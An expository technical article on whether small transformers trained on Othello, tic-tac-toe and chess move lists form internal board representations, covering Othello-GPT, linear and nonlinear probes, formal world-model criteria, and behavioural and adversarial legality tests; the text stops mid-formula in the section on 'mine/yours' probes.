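# How small transformers represent the board in Othello, tic-tac-toe and similar games

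## The games, the models and the question

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers whose sequences are text. Researchers have also trained much smaller transformers on records of board games, where each symbol is a move, to find out what forms inside a network that has only this one task. The best known is Othello-GPT, introduced in *Emergent world representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained it to extend partial games of Othello with legal moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board.

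Othello-GPT nonetheless picks legal moves almost every time, and there are two possible explanations. It may have absorbed what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves that has no link to the process behind the games. Or it may keep an internal record of the board state, meaning what stands on each square after a list of moves, and use that to predict the next move. People have the same argument about language models, but it is hard to settle because nobody can write down the world that the text describes. In a board game, a short program computes the board state exactly, so a researcher can compare the true board with the network's internals. An earlier language model, built by Toshniwal and colleagues in 2021, predicted legal chess moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the board, but they did not examine what form any internal record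 took.

Networks of this kind are legal-move predictors. Given a list of moves, their task is to give a legal next move, whether or not it is a good one.

### What makes a move legal

In tic-tac-toe, two players, X and O, take turns marking the cells of a 3 × 3 grid. The game ends when one player has three marks in a line or when all nine cells are full. A move is legal if its cell is empty and nobody has won yet.

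Othello uses an 8 × 8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on e4 and d5 and white on d4 and e5. Letters give the column and numbers the row, counted from the top. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, each move must outflank, or flank, at least one opposing disc. A new disc outflanks a horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of opposing discs when the row lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. Every outflanked disc then flips to that colour. A player forfeits the turn only when no legal move is available. The game ends when neither side has a move, and the side with more discs wins.

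The World Othello Federation's sample game opens with Black on c4 and White on c3. Black could then legally play c2:

| Turn | Move | Disc that flips | Line responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black c4 | d4, from white to black | c4–d4–e4 |
| 2 | White c3 | d4, from black to white | c3–d4–e5 |
| 3 | Black c2 | c3, from white to black | c2–c3–c4 |

The disc on d4 changes colour twice in two turns, and the disc White places on c3 turns black one turn later. Whether a move is legal depends on these colours. After c4 and c3, Black could also play d3, because the white disc on d4 now lies between d3 and the black disc on d5. If White had answered c4 with c5 instead, d4 would have stayed black and d3 would be illegal, even though it would still be empty.

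### How a transformer reads a game

To a transformer, a game is a list of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the four centre squares, which are full from the start. A token names a square and nothing else. It does not give the colour of the disc or the flips that follow, and no token stands for a forfeited turn. After a forfeit the same player moves twice running, and the list contains no sign of it. (Readers of the original paper will find C5, D6, E3 and F4 as Black's possible first moves. These are the mirror image of the Federation's c4, d3, e6 and f5, and the game is the same.)

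The network starts by looking up a vector, here a row of 512 numbers, for each token in the list. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the list. The result for move $t$ is $x_t^0$. A stack of layers then updates this vector. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ computes

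$$\tilde{x}_t^{\,l} = x_t^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1^{\,l-1},\dots,x_t^{\,l-1}), \qquad x_t^{\,l} = \tilde{x}_t^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_t^{\,l}).$$

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Everything that one layer passes on to the next goes through it.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head computes a "query" vector $q_t$ for the current position, and a "key" $k_s$ and a "value" $v_s$ for each position $s$ that it may look at. It compares the query with each key and returns a weighted average of the values:

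$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The restriction $s \le t$ is the causal mask. It prevents the network from looking ahead at the move it has to predict, so that every position in a game can serve as a separate training example.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a "neuron") through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. A neuron can therefore respond to a combination of facts, such as one square being empty while its neighbour holds an opposing disc.

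After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into one score for each token, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The training loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the move that came next in the record. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to lower the average loss.

### Othello-GPT and its two sets of games

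Othello-GPT has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, put its size at 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. All its weights, including the token vectors, are random at first, so the network starts with no information about which squares are neighbours or that the board is a grid. Li and colleagues contrast this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose designers built in the board structure and the rules.

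"Emergent World Representations" trains the same architecture on two sets of Othello games. The championship set has about 140,000 games by expert human players, taken from two online archives, with a fifth of them held back for validation. The synthetic set has 20 million training games and about 3.8 million validation games, all made of random legal moves. The resulting networks are usually called the championship model and the synthetic model. The championship model's top predicted move is illegal about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the synthetic model.

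Much of this difference probably comes from what a network must learn to predict each data set well. Cao and colleagues describe the synthetic games as uniform-random legal play, so each legal move is equally likely at each turn. After Black's c4, White has three legal replies (c3, c5 and e3), and the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one third. To reach the lowest loss, a network has to identify exactly which moves are legal. With expert games, it has to predict what an expert would play, and legality matters only because experts do not make illegal moves. The championship model also had far fewer games to learn from, so a comparison of the two models cannot separate the effect of playing style from that of the amount of data.

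Li and colleagues write that they generated the synthetic data by sampling the leaves of the game tree uniformly. Taken literally, this would favour moves that leave more ways for the game to continue, so the three replies to c4 need not be equally likely. This does not affect which moves are legal, but it would affect any calculation of the best achievable loss.

### Why the two games are different tests

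In tic-tac-toe the board follows directly from the list of moves. X makes the moves at odd turns and O those at even turns, and a mark never changes. If $y_t$ is the cell named at turn $t$, the content of cell $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_t (-1)^{t+1}\,[\,y_t = c\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The sum comes to $+1$ for an X, $-1$ for an O and 0 for an empty cell. It is a weighted sum of the input, the simplest kind of computation there is.

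Researchers look for an internal board with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a chosen fact from the network's activations. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of those activations. If it recovers a tic-tac-toe board, that is weaker evidence that the network computed the board, because the probe may only be recovering what the input already contained in linear form. Even an untrained network preserves some information from its input. Li and colleagues found that probes on an Othello-GPT with random weights beat a constant guess, which they attributed to surviving information about the moves.

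In tic-tac-toe, detecting a win does take some computation, because it depends on three cells at once, along any of eight lines. This is still easy for a transformer, since one MLP neuron per line and player could detect a win by checking that the three values of $s_c$ add up to $+3$ or $-3$. The model needs to detect wins only if the training games stop at a win. If they continue until all nine cells are full, a list of used cells is enough to predict every legal move, and the network doesn't need to track which player owns each cell. It therefore makes sense to check how the training data handle finished games before looking for a board inside a tic-tac-toe model.

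Othello has no such shortcut. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the board state as a function $B_t$ that assigns black, white or empty to each square. The rules determine each new board, and the side to move, from the ones before. With the move written in explicitly,

$$(B_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) = F(B_t, m_t, y_{t+1}),$$

where $m_t$ is the side to move. To know the colour of one disc late in the game, one generally has to know which discs flipped earlier, and that depended on the colours of other discs at the time. Even $m_t$ is not simply a matter of odd and even turns, because of forfeits. Whether a square is occupied remains easy, since it is enough to check if the square's token has appeared. Li and colleagues left that question aside for this reason and tested only for the full distinction between black, white and empty.

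An ordinary program would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT cannot do this in the obvious way, because information passes through only eight layers and a game can have up to 60 moves. If the network does represent the board, it must compute it in a more parallel way.

The games also differ in size. A tic-tac-toe grid can be filled in only 9! = 362,880 orders, so a network with millions of parameters could conceivably memorize the right answers. Othello's game tree is far too large for that, which makes success in Othello better evidence of an internal board. However, researchers can test a tic-tac-toe model on every possible game and establish that it never makes a mistake, whereas any error rate for Othello comes from a sample.

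### A board in the activations, a board in use, and the rules

If a probe reads the Othello board from the activations with few errors, the activations contain the board in a form the probe can extract. Freeborn warns against confusing this with the claim that the model uses the information. The network might carry an accurate board that has no influence on its moves.

Evidence that a model uses the board information in its activations comes mainly from interventions. A researcher changes the activations in the middle of a run so that a disc registers as black instead of white, then checks whether the predicted moves change to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on recent philosophical work which holds that an internal feature represents something only if it has a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the system exploits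 it in a way that explains the system's success.

A model could meet that standard and still play badly. For example, it might represent the board accurately but miss flanks along the longer diagonals. Whether the model also applies the rules correctly to the board it represents is a stronger claim that must be established separately.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turned the ideas of decoding and use into formal criteria for a "world model", which in this setting is an internal record of the board state that the model uses to choose its output. They cut the network at some layer, so that $f_1$ maps the input $X$ to the activations $Z$, and $f_2$ maps $Z$ to the output $Y$. In a transformer, $Z$ can be the residual stream at all positions after a given layer. The world $W$ is the game itself, and an observation function $\alpha$ produces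 the input, here the list of moves. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two maps, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, that agree:

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

For Othello, $M$ is the board state and $g$ is the probe. Both maps have to come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, such as linear ones. Without that restriction $g$ could be a complete Othello program that works out the board from stored moves, and its success would reveal little about the network. Further conditions deal with other trivial cases:

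| A world model is | if | which excludes |
|---|---|---|
| learned | no simple $h: X \to M$ gives $h = g \circ f_1$ | a board that the input already contains |
| emergent | no simple $h: Y \to M$ gives $h \circ f_2 = g$ | a board that the output already contains |
| causal | some aspect $A$ of the output depends on the activations only through $M$ | a board that plays no part in the output |
| causally complete | $f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$ for some $\varphi_2: M \to Y$ | an output that also depends on other things |

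If "simple" means linear, the condition on learning excludes a record of X's and O's in a tic-tac-toe model, because the sum for $s_c$ given above is a linear $h$. The colours of Othello discs have no such formula in general, so a record of them can count as learned. An ideal predictor for the synthetic games could have a causally complete world model, provided that $M$ includes the side to move, because which moves are legal depends only on the board and the side to move.

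Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat an approximate fit as evidence that a world model explains part of a network's behaviour, while heuristics may explain the rest. They cite Othello-GPT as a case where both seem to be present. They also do not infer a world model from good performance, because a look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from the list of moves, and they see little use in saying it has a model of the game.

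What they deliberately leave out is the effect of actions. Their criteria concern the current state of the world and do not require a network to represent how a move changes it. Cao and colleagues start from this gap, and argue that decoding boards shows little about whether a model has captured the dynamics of the game. They divide illegal Othello moves into those on occupied squares, those on empty squares that flank nothing, and those that would have been legal for the opponent. (The last are strictly a special case of flanking nothing, since the player whose turn it is flanks nothing there.)

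A definition of having learned the rules should apply to what a legal-move predictor actually produces, which is a set of probabilities. Let $L(h)$ be the set of legal moves after a list of moves $h$. A model has learned the rules if, for every $h$ that legal play can produce and that leaves at least one legal move,

$$\sum_{m \notin L(h)} p(m \mid h) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad p(m \mid h) \ge \frac{\delta}{|L(h)|} \ \text{ for each } m \in L(h),$$

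with $\varepsilon$ close to zero and $\delta$ a reasonable fraction of one. The lower bound on legal moves is there because a model that had found a single safe move for each position would otherwise pass. It is a fair demand only on models that learned from random play. Experts hardly ever make certain legal but terrible moves, and the championship model can give those moves almost no probability without being ignorant of the rules.

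The words "for every $h$" are the most important part of the definition because they include games quite unlike the training games, where a collection of correlations would be most likely to fail. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a complete look-up table for tic-tac-toe would satisfy it. Ruling out such a table requires testing on games withheld from training or looking inside the network. The definition can also be applied one rule at a time, which is useful when a model has stalled, meaning that its loss or error rate has stopped falling during training. Such a model may always avoid occupied squares but still misjudge flanks, and its overall error rate would not distinguish this from occasional mistakes of every kind.

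## What the model's moves reveal

A legal-move predictor gives every token a probability, and researchers can score those probabilities without looking inside the network. Some scores demand much more than others. Let $L(h)$ again be the set of legal moves after a list of moves $h$, and let $N$ be the number of moves in it. The top-1 illegal-move rate is the share of positions in which the single most probable move lies outside $L(h)$. The probability on legal moves is $\sum_{m \in L(h)} p(m \mid h)$. The top-$N$ agreement is

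$$\frac{|T_N(h) \cap L(h)|}{N},$$

where $T_N(h)$ contains the $N$ moves with the highest probabilities.

In the Othello position after Black's c4, White can play c3, c5 or e3. A model might give c3 a probability of 0.50, c5 0.30, the illegal move d3 0.15 and e3 0.03, with the remaining 0.02 spread over the other squares. It passes the top-1 test because its top move is legal, and it puts 0.83 of its probability on legal moves. But its top three moves are c3, c5 and d3, so it misses e3, the only legal move that flanks vertically, and the top-1 test doesn't detect this. A model can also rank every legal move above the illegal ones and still put most of its probability on illegal moves. If it gave each legal move 0.15 and each of the other 57 tokens a little under 0.01, it would have perfect top-3 agreement, but more than half of its probability would be on illegal moves.

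For Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues measured how often the model's top prediction was an illegal move, across every position of the validation games. The rate was 0.01% for the model trained on synthetic games and 93.29% for an untrained copy of the network. If the errors are independent, the trained model makes about one illegal prediction in every 170 games of 60 moves.

### Removing one of the four openings

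A network could in principle reach such a low rate by memorizing its training games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5 (c4 in the Federation's orientation of the board). Excluding this move, one of four possible first moves, removed a quarter of the game tree. The new model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on move lists that were not in its training data, which memory of whole games cannot explain.

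Memorization of boards is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that different move orders can lead to the same board, so some boards from the removed quarter may still have come up in training. This can happen as early as the third move. After c4, c3, d3, Black has discs on c4, d3, d4, d5 and e4, and White has discs on c3 and e5. The order d3, c3, c4 produces the same board, and games that open with d3 were still in the training data. But the network receives only moves, so it would still have to treat the two orders as equivalent, which is a sign that it has learned something about boards.

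The model could also pass this test with a large collection of local rules, each linking a few tokens to the legality of one square. The remaining games still included c4 as a later move, as well as flanks along every row, column and diagonal, so rules learned from three quarters of the tree could well work in the last quarter.

### Histories that reach the same state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed tests that are harder to pass with partial knowledge. They treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that determines the next state for each legal move. They prove that if a model gives positive probability to exactly the legal moves after every possible history, the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. However, a model can get the legal next moves almost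 exactly right without having anything like the game's true states.

Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a line of four does not end the game. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but it predicts illegal moves only when a column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold between 0 and 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column, where the model's predictions are faultless, is $(1000/1001)^7 \approx 0.993$.

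The solution is to look further ahead. Two states may allow the same next moves, but if they differ in any way that matters to the rules, some longer sequence of moves will be legal from one and illegal from the other. (This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata.) Tic-tac-toe gives a small example. Number the cells 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, and suppose that games stop at a win:

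| History | X holds | O holds | Legal next moves | If X now takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2, 5 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | X has won and no move is legal |
| 2, 5, 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | X has won and no move is legal |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | O can play 6, 7, 8 or 9 |

In tic-tac-toe, the histories 1, 4, 2, 5 and 2, 5, 1, 4 reach the same board, so they have the same legal continuations. The history 1, 2, 4, 5 fills the same four cells but leaves a different board. The continuation 3, 6 is legal only on that board, because on the other one 3 wins and ends the game. A model that tracked which cells were full, but not who owned them, would still predict the legal next moves perfectly after all three histories. It would also correctly treat the two equivalent histories alike. Its mistake would appear only in a test that compared longer continuations.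 If the training games ignored wins, even that test would not separate the two boards, since all three histories would have the same legal continuations.

Vafa and colleagues turn these two requirements into scores. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which they set at 0.01. The compression test takes two histories that reach the same state, samples continuations that the model accepts after one, and checks that it accepts them after the other. A single failure gives the pair a score of zero. The distinction test takes histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that reach different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $D$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $A$ be the set that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

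$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap A|}{|D|},$$

which is the share of the real differences that the model respects. Precision is the reverse, the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real. The tic-tac-toe model that tracks only full cells has a recall of zero on the histories 1, 2, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 2, 5, because it accepts the same continuations after both.

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games, picked boards that at least two of the games had reached, and sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories. They ran the tests on the two original Othello-GPT models. They also tried "detours", in which they replaced some of a model's moves with other legal moves and recorded how often the game stayed legal to the end.

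| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The synthetic model scored nearly perfectly on every measure. Between 96% and 99% of its games stayed legal at every detour rate from 1% to 50%, even when the replacement was always the legal move the model had rated least likely.

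The championship model may be better at compression than its score of zero suggests. A model of expert play gives many legal moves a probability close to the 0.01 threshold, and if one such move falls just below it, the pair fails. This is much less of a problem for the synthetic model, which should give most legal moves far more than 0.01. But the championship model also does badly with detours, which involve no threshold. At a detour rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one detour, and the model made an illegal move in 34% of games, so one unexpected move was usually enough to cause an illegal move later. Although the model errs on about 5% of positions from human games, it played only legal games when there were no detours, probably because its own choices kept it in familiar lines.

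### The whole board, or enough of it for the next move

A network might pass all of these tests without holding the complete board at any one time. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this by training networks further on new tasks, because how a network generalises from a few examples depends on which inputs it treats as similar. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and compared the copies' predictions on other histories. If a network generalises by board, two histories that reach the same board should get the same label in every run, while histories that reach different boards should often get different ones. Each property has a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

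A 12-layer Othello transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network of the same design with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore didn't improve the first score and clearly lowered the second. In four other architectures, all recurrent or state-space networks, it raised the first score but again lowered the second.

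The trained networks evidently treated some different boards as the same. To find out which ones, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal next moves with pairs that did not. In every architecture, the predictions were more alike for boards with the same legal moves, and the gap was statistically significant. They also trained networks to output the full board after each move history. The predicted boards often contained wrong discs, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the true board exactly. The researchers interpret this as the networks recovering "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

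This result is compatible with the near-perfect scores from 2024 because a transformer has access to the whole move list at every turn. It can ignore the colour of a disc that doesn't affect the current move, then work it out from the list ten moves later when it matters. A model that did this would still pass the compression and distinction tests. Those tests show that the synthetic model's moves depend on its history in the way the board requires, but they don't show that the network contains a complete board at each turn.

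There are also reasons to be cautious about the 2025 result. Predicting random labels is an odd task, because two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. Even a network that stored every square accurately would tend to give similar boards similar labels, and so would score lower on telling boards apart. Many of the test boards were probably very similar, since they all came from 210 ten-move openings that end in the same position. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike overall, and the comparison does not separate this from the effect of the legal moves themselves. The paper also gives two figures for the share of top predictions that were legal, about 90% and nearly 100%. If the lower figure is right, these networks were much worse at predicting legal moves than Othello-GPT, and the result may not apply to it.

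### Searching for chess games that break the model

All the tests so far score a model on sampled positions, which can miss the positions where it fails. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for those failures in chess. They call a model sound if it selects a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves at least one legal move, so a single counterexample proves a model unsound.

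The experiment used 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, trained on six sets of games with four training recipes. Three of the sets contain random legal games. The other three contain human games from the Millionbase collection, games played by the Stockfish chess engine, and human games from the website Lichess. The "next-token" recipe is ordinary training to predict the next move in the record. The "legal-distribution" recipe trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the legal options at each step, first over the squares of the pieces that can move, then over the destinations of the chosen piece. The other two recipes are versions of these in which a board probe is trained together with the network.

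In the test, an adversary plays White and the model plays Black. Each game starts with a ten-move opening from the model's own training data, and the adversary makes only legal moves. The strongest adversary examines all its legal moves and selects the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. A variant adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead. Each model played from 1,000 openings. The table shows how often the variant forced an error, next to the share of legal moves that the next-token model made in ordinary test games:

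| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games, next-token | Broken: next-token | Broken: legal-distribution | Broken: next-token + probe | Broken: legal-distribution + probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 91.1% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
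| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.8% | 64.4% | 98.5% | 66.1% | 99.0% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9% | 48.1% | 95.1% | 41.7% | 94.7% |

None of the 24 models is sound. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 with the LLaMA architecture, and those were no better. An error here can be an illegal move or a wrong prediction that the game has ended, and the second kind is common for some models. The strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 45% of its games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, and a false ending in 50%. Othello-GPT has no token for the end of a game, so it cannot make the second kind of error.

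The next-token models trained on the large Stockfish and Lichess sets look far more robust than the rest. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these models' moves were leading games towards familiar positions, so they replaced the openings with random legal moves. The strongest adversary had forced the Lichess next-token model into an illegal move in about 38% of games from familiar openings. This rose to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The championship Othello model failed under detours in much the same way. In both chess and Othello, a model trained on skilled play had learned to make legal moves mainly in the kinds of position such play produces.

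The recipes are harder to compare, because the percentages count games that ended in an error, and longer games give a model more chances to make one. Against an opponent that moved at random, the Lichess next-token model's games lasted about 50 moves on average (counting both players' moves), and 11% ended in an error. These games were presumably short because the model often checkmated its opponent. With the legal-distribution recipe, which doesn't train a model to prefer good moves, games lasted about 132 moves and 91% ended in an error. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models became extremely unreliable beyond that point.

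Balogh and Jelasity conclude from this breakdown that the models do not use an abstract board that is independent of sequence length. A simpler explanation is that a GPT-2 model learns a separate vector for each place in the list, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. These vectors could disrupt the network even if it represented the board well. The LLaMA models encode position differently, and some of them kept making legal moves past 150.

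An adversary that chose moves to maximise the error of a board probe on the network's last layer forced fewer mistakes than the strongest adversary. Adding a probe during training also had little effect on soundness. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from these results that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of the models. A network could still use a board in its earlier layers, which these probes did not read.

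### How much an illegal move proves

A defender of the internal-board view can reply that a model may make mistakes and still track most of the board. Soundness requires zero errors, so Othello-GPT, with an error rate of 0.01%, lacks it too. Even a success rate near 100% for the adversary is weaker evidence against an internal board than it appears. The next-token model trained on 10 million random chess games makes an illegal prediction in 0.14% of ordinary positions. Its games against the strongest adversary lasted about 52 moves, or 26 turns for White. If White has around 30 legal moves at each turn, the adversary examines nearly 800 positions in a game. At a rate of 0.14%, it would find about one error among them on average, even if the model's errors were scattered at random.

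The kinds of mistake in the chess study also give the reply some support. A model that tries to move a missing piece or one of the opponent's clearly has the board wrong. But two other kinds of mistake were always among the most common. In one, the model chose a piece that could not move, for instance because it was blocked or could not stop a check. The other was a mixed group that included jumping over pieces and moving a king next to the opposing king. A model could track the board correctly and still make these mistakes by misapplying the rules, although Balogh and Jelasity note that tracking the board incorrectly can cause them too.

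In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They report that the models learned very similar board features, and conclude that all seven had learned the layout of the board. This agreement suggests that the features reflect the game rather than the quirks of one network, but it does not show that the models use those features to choose moves.

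The clearest evidence against the reply comes from outside board games. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, then reconstructed the street map implied by the routes that one of them generated. The map contained streets that could not physically exist. To test whether the transformer had the right map but made occasional random errors, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the transformer's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the transformer's mistakes were not just random deviations from a correct map.

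A researcher could run the same kind of control in Othello by applying the exact rules to boards with a few wrong discs and comparing the resulting illegal moves with the model's. The model's overall error rate can't replace this comparison because it is a poor measure of how accurate the model's internal board is. A wrong disc often leaves the set of legal moves unchanged, as the 2025 experiments found, and an illegal move can have other causes.

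## Reading the board from the activations

Behavioural tests do not show whether Othello-GPT represents the whole board at every turn or only the discs that matter for the next move. Probes can help because researchers can train one for every square, including squares that do not affect which moves are legal.

### How a probe works

The researcher runs the finished network on many games and saves the residual stream at one layer after each move. Each saved vector $x_t^l$ consists of 512 numbers. An ordinary Othello program replays the same games and supplies the true content of every square. With the network's weights frozen, the researcher then fits a classifier that takes the vector and gives a probability to each of the three things a square can hold. The simplest version is the linear probe,

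$$p(x_t^l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W x_t^l), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times 512},$$

where the softmax function turns three scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and a score is high when the activations point strongly along that direction. A full board takes 64 of these probes, with 192 directions between them.

Li and colleagues also used a two-layer probe,

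$$p(x_t^l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x_t^l)\big), \qquad W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times 512},\; W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times H},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $H$ is the number of hidden units. This probe is itself a small neural network and can compute things that no weighted sum can.

The researcher fits either probe by adjusting its weights to raise the probability it gives to the right answer, then measures its errors on positions left out of the fitting. If errors are rare, the activations contain enough information for the probe to work out the board. A linear probe computes very little, so the network must have done most of the computation. The network can also use information most easily when it is stored in linear directions, because each attention head and neuron in the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

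### Looking for black and white

Li and colleagues trained their probes to label each square black, white or empty. They used 80% of the pairs of activations and squares for fitting and the rest for validation. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong after each of the eight layers, for the synthetic model and for a copy with random weights:

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained network | Two-layer, untrained network | Two-layer, trained network |
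|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes never got below 20% error, only slightly better than on the untrained network. The two-layer probe reached 1.7% after layer 7, or about one wrong square per board. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between the linear and two-layer probes. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

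The linear probes get 20% to 30% of squares wrong, and most of their success comes from telling full squares from empty ones. After $t$ moves the board holds $t + 4$ discs, so over turns 1 to 59 an average of 34 of the 64 squares are full, or 53%. A probe that always predicted "empty" would therefore be wrong 53% of the time. (Li and colleagues give 52.95% for this guess in their text and an error rate of 47% in a footnote. The disc count suggests that 47% is the share it gets right.) A probe that perfectly separated full squares from empty ones, but guessed the colour of each disc at random, would be wrong on half of the 53%, or about 27%.

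The probes on the untrained network score almost exactly that. This makes sense because an attention head with random weights gives roughly equal weight to all the earlier moves. Its output is therefore close to an average of their vectors, and a linear probe can tell from that average which moves were played. The trained network's 20.4% is not much better. If all the mistakes are on occupied squares, the probe gets the colour wrong for about 38% of the discs.

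Li and colleagues also found that two-layer probes of moderate size read a square less accurately when it had just changed or had not changed for many moves. They suggest that the network needs some time to register a change, and later partly forgets the square's state.

### Mine, yours and empty

The linear probes failed because they were trained with black/white/empty labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same synthetic model and trained linear probes to say whether a square held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing. They had 3.5 million games for training, though about 100,000 samples were enough, and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one wrong square in every four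 boards. With black/white/empty labels, linear probes on the same network were right on about 75% of squares, and even two-layer probes, which are more powerful, reached at most 98.7%.

A disc's colour depends on two facts together: whether it is "mine", and who is about to move. It is white when exactly one of the statements "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move" is true. Logicians call this an exclusive-or. Let $u$ be $+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is yours, and let $v$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. A linear readout of these two facts gives the score $au + bv + c$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

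| To move | The disc is | $u$ | $v$ | Its colour | The score must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | $+1$ | $+1$ | black | $a + b + c > 0$ |
| White | yours | $-1$ | $-1$ | black | $-a - b + c > 0$ |
| Black | yours | $-1$ | $+1$ | white | $-a + b + c < 0$ |
| White | mine | $+1$ | $-1$ | white | $a - b + c < 0$ |

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives $2c > 0$, and adding the two for white discs gives $2c < 0$. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfies both. More training data would not help, because the probe would need a single direction that points one way on Black's turns and the opposite way on White's.

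Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. The sum

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u - v)$$

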